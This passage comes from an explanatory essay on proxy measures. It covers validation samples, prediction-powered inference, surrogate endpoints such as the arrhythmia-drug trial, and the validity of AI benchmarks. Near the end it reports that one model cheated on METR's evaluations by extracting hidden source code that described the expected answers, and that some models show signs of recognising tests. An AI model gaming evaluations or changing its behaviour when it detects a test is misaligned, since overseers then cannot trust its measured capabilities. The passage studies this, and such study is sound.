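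The biased conclusion was that Black and White patients with the same score had the same medical need. The algorithm's predictions of cost were not the problem, and it did not estimate any causal effect. But the biased conclusion distorted the decision about whom to help, which also relied on the causal assumption that the patients with the greatest need would benefit most from the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues did not test that assumption. Someone with five conditions that doctors can't do much about may benefit less than someone with two neglected ones, so a better measure of need might still be a poor guide to benefit.

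The number of chronic conditions is itself a proxy for need. People who see doctors less often have fewer chances to get a diagnosis, so the count may also understate Black patients' illness. If so, the true disparity was larger than the measured one.

### Correcting the estimate with a small accurate sample

If researchers can measure the true outcome accurately for some people, they can estimate the bias and subtract it:

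corrected effect = proxy effect in the full sample + (true effect − proxy effect, both in the small sample).

Epidemiologists call the small sample a validation sample. Suppose the smoking trial has 10,000 pupils, half in each group. The programme really reduces smoking from 30% to 27%, and smokers admit it at the same rates as before. The researchers give 500 randomly chosen pupils from each group a saliva test, which we'll assume is accurate.

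| | Control | Programme | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 pupils: say they smoke | 27.0% | 18.9% | −8.1 points |
| The 1,000 tested: say they smoke | 27.0% | 19.4% | −7.6 points |
| The 1,000 tested: smoke, according to the test | 30.4% | 27.8% | −2.6 points |

The corrected effect is −8.1 + (−2.6 + 7.6) = −3.1 points, close to the true −3. Its standard error is about 1.6 points, compared with 2.9 for the tests alone, so adding the self-reports improves precision about as much as 2,000 extra tests would. The 95% interval just includes zero. The uncorrected estimate has a standard error of only 0.8 points, but its interval is far from the true effect.

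The small sample has to come from both groups because the error differs between them. If the researchers tested only the control group, they would find that 90% of smokers admit to smoking. Applying this rate to both groups would give smoking rates of 30% and 21%, for an effect of −9 points, which is worse than no correction. The sample also has to be random. If the researchers asked for volunteers, smokers who had denied smoking would have reason to refuse. If they all refused, the tests would agree with every report and the correction would be zero.

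Trials often lack a random validation sample. In the ASPIRE trial, clinicians recorded what parents had received, but only a non-random subset of parents gave their own reports. *Estimating the average treatment effect in cluster-randomized trials with misclassified outcomes* (2025) warns that relying on the clinicians' records could cause misclassification bias and relying on the parents' reports, selection bias.

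Researchers checking a random sample can include more of the records where errors matter most, provided they know each record's chance of selection and weight the records accordingly. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), which deals with AI-labelled treatments instead of outcomes, gives an example in which 13% of records are treated and the labels miss 55% of these. A simple random sample of 250 records would contain only about 18 misses, and the precision of the correction would depend on them. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends weighting for unequal chances of selection when checking language models that label online content, and warns that error rates from a convenience sample can make the correction wrong.

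Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the same idea to predictions from any machine-learning model. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version that estimates an average as

λ · (average prediction in the large sample) + average of (true value − λ · prediction) in the small sample.

Doing this for each group and subtracting the results gives an estimate of the effect. Setting λ to 1 gives essentially the correction above, while setting it to 0 ignores the predictions. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the predictions are biased. But if the predictions are mostly noise, a λ of 1 can make the estimate less precise than using the small sample alone, so a λ near 0 is better.

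*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) offers a rule of thumb that predictions reduce the number of accurate measurements needed by a fraction of about R². In the smoking trial, self-reports explain about 75% of the variance in true smoking within the groups, so the researchers would need about a quarter as many tests if they had unlimited self-reports, and need about a third as many with 10,000 pupils. *Beyond Point Predictions* (2026) proposes using the model's whole range of predicted outcomes instead of a single prediction, and shows that in large samples this is never less precise than using the accurate measurements alone.

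These guarantees require a model trained on different cases from those used to correct it. Otherwise, according to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), the model's errors look too small and the confidence intervals are too narrow. The "true" measurements must also be accurate. Suppose a saliva test misses pupils who smoke but stopped for a few days before the test. If the programme made such pauses more common, the corrected estimate would be biased. Finally, the method needs some true outcomes, which researchers won't have if they must judge a treatment years before its main effects appear.

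## When the proxy is an earlier result standing in for the outcome

When the outcome takes years to appear, researchers often judge a treatment by an earlier or more easily measured result, called a surrogate. A drug trial may measure blood pressure instead of strokes, and a website may count this month's visits instead of next year's subscriptions. Even a perfectly measured surrogate can mislead, because a treatment can improve it and still make the outcome worse.

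### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many heart attack survivors have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), these beats were a known risk factor for sudden death, but nobody knew whether suppressing them with drugs would save lives.

The trial recruited people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. The researchers tested whether one of three drugs (encainide, flecainide or moricizine) suppressed a patient's extra beats. If one did, they randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo, so the comparison included only patients whose surrogate the drug could improve.

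The researchers stopped giving encainide and flecainide early, after an average of ten months, because too many patients on them were dying. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5%).

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
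| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

Most of the extra deaths came from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. A second trial continued with moricizine. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* explains that the researchers stopped that one early too, because the drug caused too many cardiac deaths in the first two weeks and had little chance of showing a long-term benefit.

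If extra beats were only a sign of a damaged heart, suppressing them would have done nothing, which could explain why the drugs didn't help but not why they killed people. The drugs probably also caused fatal arrhythmias in some patients. A recent review, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, argues that doctors have since applied the result too widely, to patients with heart conditions that the trial did not study. That may be right, but the surrogate predicted a benefit for the patients the trial did study.

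### Prentice's condition

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition that a valid surrogate should meet. Given the surrogate, the treatment should carry no further information about the outcome:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate).

This condition is called surrogacy. If it holds, treated and untreated people with the same surrogate value have the same outcomes on average, so any effect on the outcome must show up as a change in the surrogate.

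*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) gives two requirements for using an earlier result, or surrogate, in place of the outcome. The treatment's whole effect on the outcome must pass through the surrogate, and nothing unmeasured may influence both the surrogate and the outcome. The heart drugs probably failed the first requirement, since they seem to have killed people by a route other than the extra beats.

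The second requirement is easier to overlook. Randomising the treatment does not randomise the surrogate, just as the scholarship lottery did not randomise skill.

### The surrogate paradox

Suppose a streaming service tests a feature that plays the next episode automatically. Let A be 1 for users who get the feature and 0 for the others, S the hours they watch, Y the months they keep subscribing, and U their free time, which nobody measures:

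S = A + U

Y = −0.5 · S + 2 · U

U has a variance of 1. It is independent of A because the service assigns the feature at random. The feature adds an hour of watching, and each hour watched shortens the subscription by half a month, perhaps because people run out of things to watch. People with more free time watch more and also subscribe for longer.

Within each group, users watch different amounts only because they have different amounts of free time. Someone who watches one more hour has one more unit of free time, so their subscription lasts −0.5 + 2 = 1.5 months longer. Watch time and subscription length are perfectly correlated in both groups, and an analyst would predict that the feature adds 1.5 months. The feature actually shortens subscriptions by half a month, even though its whole effect passes through watching, which makes this an example of the surrogate paradox.

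To see how Prentice's condition fails, substitute U = S − A into the second equation:

Y = 1.5 · S − 2 · A.

Among users who watch the same number of hours, those with the feature stay subscribed for two months less than those without it. They needed less free time to reach those hours, and people with less free time leave sooner. The feature and free time both increase viewing hours, so adjusting for hours creates the same bias as in the example of the firm that hired anyone who had a degree or was very able. An analyst who relies on the surrogate uses the 1.5 and leaves out the −2.

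Confounding can bias an estimate without reversing its sign. If each hour watched lengthened the subscription by half a month and each unit of free time added one month, the slope within each group would still be 1.5, and the analyst would overestimate the effect threefold. Bibaut and colleagues think such overestimates are very common on subscription platforms.

They also describe a version in which the feature affects some users differently from others. Suppose half of the users are loyal and never cancel, and the feature makes them watch two more hours. The other half are wavering. The feature annoys them, so they watch half an hour less, and each lost hour raises their chance of cancelling by 4 percentage points. Average watching rises by 0.75 hours, but the overall cancellation rate also rises by 1 percentage point, even though watching more never makes anyone cancel.

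### Conditions that rule the paradox out

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) defined a "consistent" surrogate to exclude the paradox. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) describes two requirements of this definition for the binary case. The surrogate must be a mediator, and the treatment's effect on the surrogate times the surrogate's effect on the outcome must have the same sign as the treatment's effect on the outcome. The sign condition holds in the streaming example, since 1 × (−0.5) and the true effect are both negative. The analyst goes wrong by mistaking the association of 1.5 for the surrogate's effect, and can't learn that effect from an ordinary trial because it doesn't randomise the surrogate.

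Margueritte and colleagues point out that most published criteria for surrogates have a similar defect. Some depend on how the treatment's effect on a person's surrogate relates to its effect on the same person's outcome. Even infinitely many trials couldn't show this, because nobody is both treated and untreated.

Other conditions are testable. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, credit Yin and colleagues (2020) with testable conditions that are sufficient and almost necessary for excluding the paradox, and Hsiao and colleagues (2026) with further sufficient ones. A simple set that we can check directly is

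- for any value of the surrogate, at least as large a share of treated people as of untreated people exceed it
- among untreated people, the average outcome rises with the surrogate
- among people with the same surrogate value, treated people do at least as well on average as untreated people.

The first two conditions mean that the average outcome would not fall if untreated people had the treated group's surrogate values but kept the untreated relation between surrogate and outcome. The third means that the treated group's average outcome is at least as high as it would be in that hypothetical case. Together, the three conditions guarantee that the treatment does not lower the average outcome. In the streaming example, the first two hold and the third fails by two months.

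Testing the third condition requires a trial that measured the outcome, and such a trial already shows whether the treatment works. The test is therefore useful mainly for judging later treatments, but these may not meet the condition even if earlier ones did. For example, testing the condition for an older heart drug would not have shown that encainide caused fatal arrhythmias.

Liu and colleagues propose a more cautious use of surrogates. They convert the surrogate into a score, chosen to best predict individual effects in the worst case across the possible relations between people's results with and without treatment. When the data can't rule out that the surrogate and the outcome move in opposite directions, the score shrinks towards zero. This protects against harmful mistakes but discards some of the information in surrogates that would have worked.

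### The surrogate index

A single early result will rarely capture everything a treatment does. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early results into one prediction. Their method has three steps:

1. In historical data that record both the early results and the outcome, fit a model that predicts the outcome from the early results and people's background characteristics.
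2. Use this model to predict the outcome for everyone in the new experiment.
3. Subtract the control group's average prediction from the treatment group's.

The historical data do not have to record who got the treatment, and the experiment can end before the outcome appears. But the method needs two assumptions besides randomisation. One is surrogacy in the experiment, given people's background characteristics. The other is comparability, meaning that the early results and the outcome have the same relationship in the experiment as in the historical data.

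Suppose that in the historical data, people with a job one year after losing their last one go on to earn $20,000 a year, while people without one earn $12,000. A training programme raises the share with a job after a year from 40% to 50%. The surrogate index predicts an average earnings gain of 0.1 × $8,000 = $800 a year.

If the programme pushes people into temporary jobs that lead to later earnings of only $18,000, surrogacy fails. The trained group then earns $15,000 on average and the control group $15,200, so the programme reduces earnings by $200. If instead the labour market has changed since the historical data were collected, and having a job after a year now raises later earnings by only $4,000, comparability fails and the true effect is $400.

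Using more early results makes it more likely that together they capture the treatment's whole effect. Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) point out in *Targeting for long-term outcomes* that it also reduces attenuation from measurement error. But each early result may have its own confounders, so Margueritte and colleagues warn that it is harder to argue there is no confounding for a set of results than for one.

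Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training experiment in California, where they could compare its predictions with what happened. Using employment rates from the first year and a half, they accurately estimated the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from measuring employment over the whole period. This is encouraging, but early employment is an unusually good surrogate for later employment because both measure the same thing. A surrogate that measures something different from the outcome, such as a test score used for later earnings, can fail in more ways.

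### Experiments at technology firms

Technology firms can check surrogates more often than most researchers because they run many experiments and can let some continue. But they usually want to know the effect of a permanent change, while the surrogate index estimates the lasting effect of a treatment that has ended. Users may click a button because it is new and then lose interest, or they may need weeks to learn to use it.

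In *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023), Huang, Wang and colleagues extended the method to treatments that continue. They predict each period's results from the treatment and the previous period's results, and repeat this into the future. In two experiments on the Chinese social network WeChat, each with over a million users, they compared the predictions with the effects that later appeared. The bias was 59.8% lower on average than that of two simpler methods, one of which assumes the effect stays constant. Two experiments are too few to tell how the method would do on other products.

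Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested surrogacy and comparability together in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, using 196 experiments from the delivery company DoorDash. If both assumptions hold and the relationships are linear, the relationship between earlier and later results should be the same for control-group averages as for treatment effects. The two relationships clearly differed (p = 0.000023). The test does not show which assumption failed or how much bias resulted.

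Their alternative takes past experiments whose early effects resembled those of the new one, and fits a line that predicts the effect on day 55 from the effects on days 6 to 19. On later experiments, this gave smaller errors than predicting the treatment and control groups' averages and subtracting one from the other. They could not compare it with the surrogate index, which needs data on individual users.

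### Allowing for unmeasured confounding

Past experiments can also remove the confounding in the streaming example. Suppose the service has tested many features that change watching by different amounts. Randomisation gives every group the same average free time, apart from chance, so a feature that adds one hour of watching shortens subscriptions by half a month, and one that adds two hours shortens them by a month. A line through the groups' averages has a slope of −0.5, which is the true effect of watching. Bibaut and colleagues use past experiments this way, as instrumental variables.

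Some of the confounding returns when the experiments are small. If each group has only 100 users and the features' true effects on watching have a standard deviation of 0.1 hours, chance differences in free time between groups are as large as the features' effects. Groups that happen to have more free time both watch more and subscribe for longer, so the slope converges to +0.5 as the service runs more experiments. With 10,000 users per group, it converges to −0.48.

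Bibaut and colleagues solve this by splitting each group's users in half and combining the average from one half with the average from the other. Chance differences in the two halves are unrelated, so they cancel over many experiments. The basic method still assumes that features affect subscriptions only through watching, but the researchers also describe how some early results can act as proxies for effects that don't pass through the other early results.

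Organisations without many experiments need another approach. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) combines the surrogate index with proximal causal inference, which uses two proxies for an unobserved confounder. In the paper's job training example, the confounders are ability and motivation, and the proxies can be a test taken before the training and a survey afterwards about people's confidence in looking for work. The two proxies must meet much the same conditions as before, with early employment in place of the treatment.

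When Hung and Chen applied the method to Job Corps, an American training programme for young people, their estimates closely matched the experimental results in cases where the ordinary surrogate index was biased. But the method can't detect an effect that bypasses the surrogates, because the experimental data lack the outcome and the historical data lack the treatment.

### Surrogacy among people and among trials

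Buyse and colleagues (2000) distinguished two properties of surrogates that people often confuse. Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues (2026) explain in *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* that an individual-level surrogate is associated with the outcome among patients. With a trial-level surrogate, the average treatment effect on the surrogate predicts the average treatment effect on the outcome across many trials. Each property has its own R². The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in treatment effects on the outcome that treatment effects on the surrogate explain.

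In the streaming example, both values of R² would be 1 if the service ran large experiments with different features. But the slope would be +1.5 across users and −0.5 across experiments. The service could safely use watching as a surrogate if it knew the slope across experiments and treated an increase in watching as a sign that a feature worsens the outcome. A trial-level surrogate therefore does not have to satisfy Prentice's condition, and a strong correlation among patients does not show that a surrogate will predict a treatment's effect on the outcome.

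Measuring trial-level surrogacy requires data from many trials that recorded both the surrogate and the outcome. *A meta-analysis of GFR slope as a surrogate endpoint for kidney failure* (Inker, Collier and colleagues, 2023) covered 66 trials with 186,312 participants. The surrogate was how fast the kidneys' filtration rate declined, and the outcome was kidney failure or a severe loss of kidney function. The trial-level R² was 0.97 (95% interval 0.82–1.00) when the decline was measured from the start of treatment to three years. Leaving out the first three months lowered it to 0.55 (0.25–0.77).

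The version that included those months predicted patients' outcomes much better, even though some drugs cause a temporary drop in filtration just after patients start taking them, which could be a reason to leave those months out. The figure of 0.97 may make the surrogate look somewhat better than it is, because a doubling of blood creatinine was one way to meet the outcome definition, and doctors usually calculate the filtration rate from creatinine.

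Hughes and colleagues argue that researchers should also report a prediction interval, the range in which the result of a new trial is likely to fall. A surrogate's predictions may be badly wrong in every trial, too high in half and too low in the other half, yet unbiased on average. A narrow confidence interval for the average would not reveal these errors. Even a prediction interval relies on the assumption that the new treatment resembles the old ones. This assumption also matters when AI developers use gains on an evaluation to predict gains in use.

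### Choosing whom to treat

A surrogate may also have to show who should get a treatment. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules*, give examples in which it correlates strongly with the outcome and selects the wrong people. In the first,

surrogate = treatment + α · X + noise

outcome = −treatment + α · X + noise,

where X is a characteristic that half of people have, half of people get the treatment at random, and both noise terms have a variance of 1. The correlation between surrogate and outcome is (α² − 1)/(α² + 5). With α = 10 it is 0.94, because X dominates both variables. But the treatment raises the surrogate by 1 and lowers the outcome by 1 for everybody. The surrogate says to treat everyone, and the right decision is to treat no one.

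When there are too few places for everyone, getting the direction of the effect right for each person is still not enough. Suppose a school can give extra lessons to only half its pupils. It can measure gains on a test at the end of the lessons, but it cares about the final exam two years later.

| Half of the pupils | Gain in the early test | Gain in the final exam |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 3 points | 3 points |
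| Group 2 | 4 points | 2 points |

The lessons help everyone on both tests. A school that relies on the early test will teach group 2, and those pupils will gain an average of 2 points on the final exam. Choosing pupils at random would raise the average gain to 2.5 points, and teaching group 1 would raise it the most. Xu and colleagues therefore propose judging a surrogate by how much of the outcome people lose when they follow it, and by whether following it gives better results than choosing at random.

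A test at the *Boston Globe* gave a better result. Yang and colleagues ran an experiment with about 45,000 digital subscribers, giving some of them a discount for eight weeks. They built a surrogate index from six months of payments and reading habits, and used it to decide which subscribers should get discounts. Once they knew the long-term revenue, they used it to work out a second rule for whom they should have chosen. The two rules performed about equally well, and both did better than a rule based on short-term results alone. The surrogates included early payments, which are part of the revenue the newspaper wanted to increase.

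### Why researchers use surrogates anyway

Without a surrogate, detecting a drug's effect often takes a trial so large that nobody will run it. Suppose 3.5% of untreated patients die within ten months, as in the placebo group of the arrhythmia trial, and a drug prevents a quarter of those deaths. A trial would need about 12,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting this. If the drug improves a surrogate by half a standard deviation, a trial with about 130 patients has the same chance of detecting that improvement.

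Sometimes even a very large trial could not measure the outcome itself. Hughes and colleagues give the example of yellow fever vaccines in Europe, where the virus does not circulate, so researchers measure antibodies instead of infections. Refusing to use surrogates can also distort which treatments get developed. Bibaut and colleagues cite research on cancer drugs by Budish and colleagues, who found that researchers favour treatments they can evaluate quickly. A good surrogate would make it easier to develop drugs for patients whose outcomes take longest to appear.

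HIV viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, has held up well as a surrogate. It falls within weeks of starting effective treatment, while AIDS may take years to develop. In the 1990s, regulators began accepting it as evidence for new drugs, and the drug combinations that suppressed the virus also greatly reduced deaths from AIDS. There was good reason to expect this, because the virus causes the disease and the drugs work by stopping it from multiplying.

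Counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, have a more mixed record. They also rise when antiviral drugs work, and patients with higher counts tend to stay healthier. But *Interleukin-2 Therapy in Patients with HIV Infection* (2009) reports two trials of a drug that raises the count by stimulating the immune system directly. Among the more than 5,000 patients in the two trials, those who got the drug alongside antivirals had clearly higher counts than those on antivirals alone, but they were no less likely to fall seriously ill or die.

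## Whether benchmark scores measure capability equally well for the models compared

Developers can observe how an AI model performs on a test but not its capability, so they use benchmark scores as a proxy. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GSM8K, for example, consists of school maths word problems, and a model scores a point for each correct answer. According to *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), GSM8K is supposed to measure "multi-step mathematical reasoning", which covers much more than school maths.

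We can write a score as

score = capability + other causes,

where capability is the share of tasks of the relevant kind that the model can do. The other causes include wrong answer keys, practice on similar questions and the software that runs the test. For two models A and B,

A's score − B's score = difference in capability + (A's other causes − B's other causes).

The term in brackets is the bias, as it is when errors differ between the two groups of a trial. If a benchmark understates every model's capability by 10 points, the differences between their scores are still correct. The same condition applies when comparing one model before and after a change, such as a new training method. The change is the treatment, and it must not affect the score except by changing the capability.

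### Faulty tasks

Suppose that the scoring rejects every correct answer on a share f of a benchmark's tasks, so no model can pass them. A model that can do a share c of these tasks, and the same share of the rest, will score (1 − f) · c. Its score is too low by f · c, which is larger for better models, so the gap between any two models shrinks by the factor 1 − f. If f is 0.3, models that can do 90% and 70% of the tasks will score 63% and 49%. The models are still ranked correctly, but the gap is 14 points instead of 20. The ratio of their failure rates is distorted more, because the weaker model really fails three times as often as the stronger one but will seem to fail only 1.4 times as often.

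SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from open-source software projects. In each, a model reads a description of a bug and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a function with a particular name. Others checked for extra features that the description didn't ask for.

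The audit found 82 faulty tasks, about 16% of the benchmark. Because it picked tasks that a model often failed, the share of faulty tasks it found does not apply to the whole benchmark. If no model could pass the 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and part of that slowdown may have come from the tests.

But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. The fault should have hurt every model equally, but it helped those trained on the project's later history. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the whole six-month improvement. That doesn't prove that memory produced the improvement, since earlier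 models may have solved some of the same tasks.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which covers 731 tasks. A review that relied mainly on AI agents judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and human engineers judged 34.1% broken. Some tests let incomplete fixes pass. This was the main problem in 4.1% of tasks according to the agents' review and 9.4% according to the engineers.

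The simple formula makes the benchmark look better than these numbers justify. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks. Sound tasks and tasks with lax tests together make up only 75–77%, so it must also have passed some tasks where the tests were too strict or the instructions were incomplete or misleading. It may have seen the original fix or guessed well. Either way, a model that is better at working out what hidden tests require will outscore another that programs equally well.

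Mathematics benchmarks have the same problem. In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published a corrected version of its FrontierMath benchmark that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier went from 50 problems to 43. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the corrected tier, which no model could reach while many of the answer keys were wrong. Comparing a score from before the correction with one from after it therefore mixes a change of model with a change of test.

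### Practice at the test

A model that saw the test questions during training has an advantage on them that it may not have on new questions. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) lists independence between the test data and the model as one condition for generalising from a score. OpenAI's audit suggests that SWE-bench Verified failed this condition for every leading model the audit checked. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks.

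A developer can also train a model on the kind of question in a test without using the actual questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tested 56 models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began reporting training that resembled the tests. Among models trained with the same amount of computation, the newer ones scored much higher.

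The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on similar questions and retested them. They also rewrote two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, as multiple-choice tests like MMLU.

| Benchmark | Gap between newer and older models | Gap after equal training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC Challenge, as multiple choice | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
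| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

None of the gaps in the last column is statistically significant. The researchers also reproduced the original gap deliberately by giving the extra training only to older models, which then scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K than identical models without it.

Memorised questions can't easily explain the MMLU result, because the newer models' lead fell to under a point when the same questions were used in a different format. Instead of listing the options and asking the model to pick one, the researchers calculated which answer the model rated as the most likely continuation of the question. On ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, the newer models had no significant lead in this format to begin with. So the newer models were better at multiple choice, but probably didn't know much more.

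Equal training also changed the ranking of model families. Before this training, Qwen 1.5 scored clearly higher than Llama 2, and the Pythia models did no better than chance. Afterwards, all three families had similar scores for the same amount of computation.

After the extra training, models trained with more computation still scored higher, and the relation between computation and score became tighter (on MMLU, R² rose from 0.94 to 0.99), so the extra training does not simply make all models look alike.

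The GSM8K result is harder to interpret than the MMLU one, because a model may well learn some maths from about 600,000 extra problems. If so, the adjustment removes part of a real difference in capability. Whether practice counts as bias depends on the target variable, as it did with "ability" in the schooling studies. Someone who wants to use a model as it comes should use the unadjusted scores, while someone who plans to train it further for a particular job should prefer the adjusted ones.

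More recent work supports the same conclusion. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) prepares models using one question from the benchmark and practice on the rest, without a separate training set. Model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another maths benchmark, differed before this preparation and were more similar after it. Unequal prior practice would explain this change, although closer agreement does not by itself show that the new ranking is right.

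The usual checks wouldn't detect this kind of practice. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark tasks to look for copies and close paraphrases. That is a sensible precaution against memorised answers, but a model can still get plenty of practice at a format from original tasks.

### The software around the model

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and determines how much information the model retains from one step to the next. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games that a model has to work out without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two results for the same model on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which keeps only the notes the model writes, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves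 the model's private reasoning and summarises long conversations. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter harness.

Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison. When both models use the Standard harness, Astra's lead is 55 points instead of 92.

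Comparing models on the same harness can still be unfair, because the harness may suit some models better than others. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the company trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning, which the official harness discarded after each move. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without any company's special settings keeps comparisons fair.

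Both positions are reasonable, because they concern different target variables. The Standard harness measures how models perform under identical conditions, and the Provider Adapter measures how a model performs with the tools its developer built for it. The choice could decide which model looks better. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness, against an official score of 30.16%. If that is right, Astra's lead of more than 30 points under standard conditions disappears when each model has a harness that suits it. But this is a vendor's claim about its own product, and a test on which both models score nearly 100% can't show which is better.

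### When models cheat

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. When METR changed its tasks and testing software in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% (METR, 2026). The models had not changed, so either the old test or the new one must have measured capability less well for some of them than for others.

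In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of the model's capability depends on how one treats such attempts.

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
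| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, and counting it as success assumes that it could. Leaving those attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. For a model that rarely cheats, the three rules would give nearly the same result, so the choice of rule changes Sol's position relative to other models. The Decoder notes that one rule puts Sol below Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 16 hours or more, and another puts it far above. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, so the comparison would be unreliable even without cheating. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust and thinks, partly from other benchmarks, that Sol is not far ahead of the best existing models.

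Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. If recognising a test changes a model's score, it could explain part of any difference between the two versions' scores.

### What a score is supposed to measure

So far, capability has meant the share of relevant tasks that a model can do. For school maths, most people would agree on which tasks are relevant. For "reasoning" they wouldn't. Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, and Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts of it:

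- On the causal account, a test is valid if the capability exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores.
- On the nomological account, a capability is defined by its relations to other things. Scores on a reasoning test should correlate with scores on logic puzzles and memory tests in the way that a theory of reasoning predicts.
- On the inferential account, validity belongs to the conclusion that somebody draws from a score, and depends on the evidence for that conclusion.

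Freiesleben prefers the nomological account. He thinks that it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, and that the inferential account explains too little about what the test measures. The equation at the start of this section treats capability as a cause of the score, so the first objection seems to apply to it. We can keep the equation by defining capability as average performance on a stated range of tasks under stated conditions, because this definition doesn't require anything called "reasoning" to exist inside the model.

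The nomological account has its own weakness as a way to compare models. If practice on multiple-choice questions raises a model's scores on tests of reasoning, knowledge and memory, the scores may correlate just as the theory predicts, and the correlations alone can't show that practice was responsible.

Few benchmark designers address any of this. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 mostly recent articles that introduced benchmarks. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% gave any evidence of construct validity. Reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately, so these percentages are rough.

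Just 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, a serious omission because small benchmarks are noisy. A model that can do 80% of tasks of some kind will typically score about 2 points too high or too low on a random sample of 500 tasks, and about 6 points off on a sample of 43.

Bean and colleagues also found that 21.1% of benchmarks require answers in a particular format, such as a structured data file. A model that can solve the problem but gets the format wrong receives no credit, so the requirement can distort comparisons between models even when the questions and answer keys are perfect.

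### What agreement between benchmarks can show

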